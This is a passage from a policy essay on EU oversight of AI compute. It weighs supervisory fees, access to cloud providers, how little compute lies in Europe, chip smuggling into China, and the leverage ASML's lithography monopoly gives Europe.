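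The supervisory fee might work better for compute than for platforms. The Commission ended up in court over how to count a platform's users, whereas data-centre operators already report their installed power. A fee per megawatt would be simple to calculate, but it would also charge operators whose machines are not used for AI unless the law exempted them.

The DSA's power to question other businesses matters more for inspecting computing power than it did for platforms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. The invoices and logs may therefore belong to a cloud company, which the Commission cannot question under Article 91 of the AI Act. The United States had a closer precedent for this than the DSA. Ansari recounts that a 2023 executive order required companies with very large computing clusters to report them, and cloud companies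 to report when foreign customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat.

### Chips outside the region

The bigger problem is reach, because little of the world's AI compute is in Europe. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for European AI policy, puts Europe's share at about 5%. The exact numbers depend on the method. An older Epoch AI dataset, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, gave China 15% of the capacity in large clusters in May 2025, but it too showed only marginal shares for Germany and France.

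An EU inspectorate that counted every AI chip on its territory would thus cover perhaps a twentieth of the world's total. Customers elsewhere would be using some of those chips, because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many clusters are available remotely. European developers can likewise rent chips in Texas.

Distance mattered less with platforms because officials could test a service like X from Brussels. The Commission can fine an AI developer or restrict its model if the developer's figures are false, but these powers apply to the company selling the model and do not give officials the right to enter a data centre in Tennessee. If the developer never offers the model in Europe, the EU does not have even those powers.

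The EU could allow a developer to sell a model in its market only if inspectors, or an authority they trusted, had checked the site where the model was trained. The developer would need its cloud company to agree to the inspection. The EU has some influence over cloud companies, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and all of them do business in Europe. But the US government could forbid the inspections, and its reaction to a €120 million fine on X suggests that it might.

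Outsiders without access can make only rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even 290,000 would be enough for a hundred simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Trade records can expose part of such a flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A government can learn from such a gap that chips are missing from the accounts, but not which building they are in.

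Besides its consumer market, Europe has a source of influence in the Dutch company ASML, which Harack and colleagues point out is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. European governments could in principle tie the sale or servicing of those machines to a registry of the chips they produce. The registry would cover chips wherever they ended up, but only new ones, and it would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and probably of Taiwan, where most of these chips are made. Another regional body could not copy this advantage, however closely it followed the DSA.
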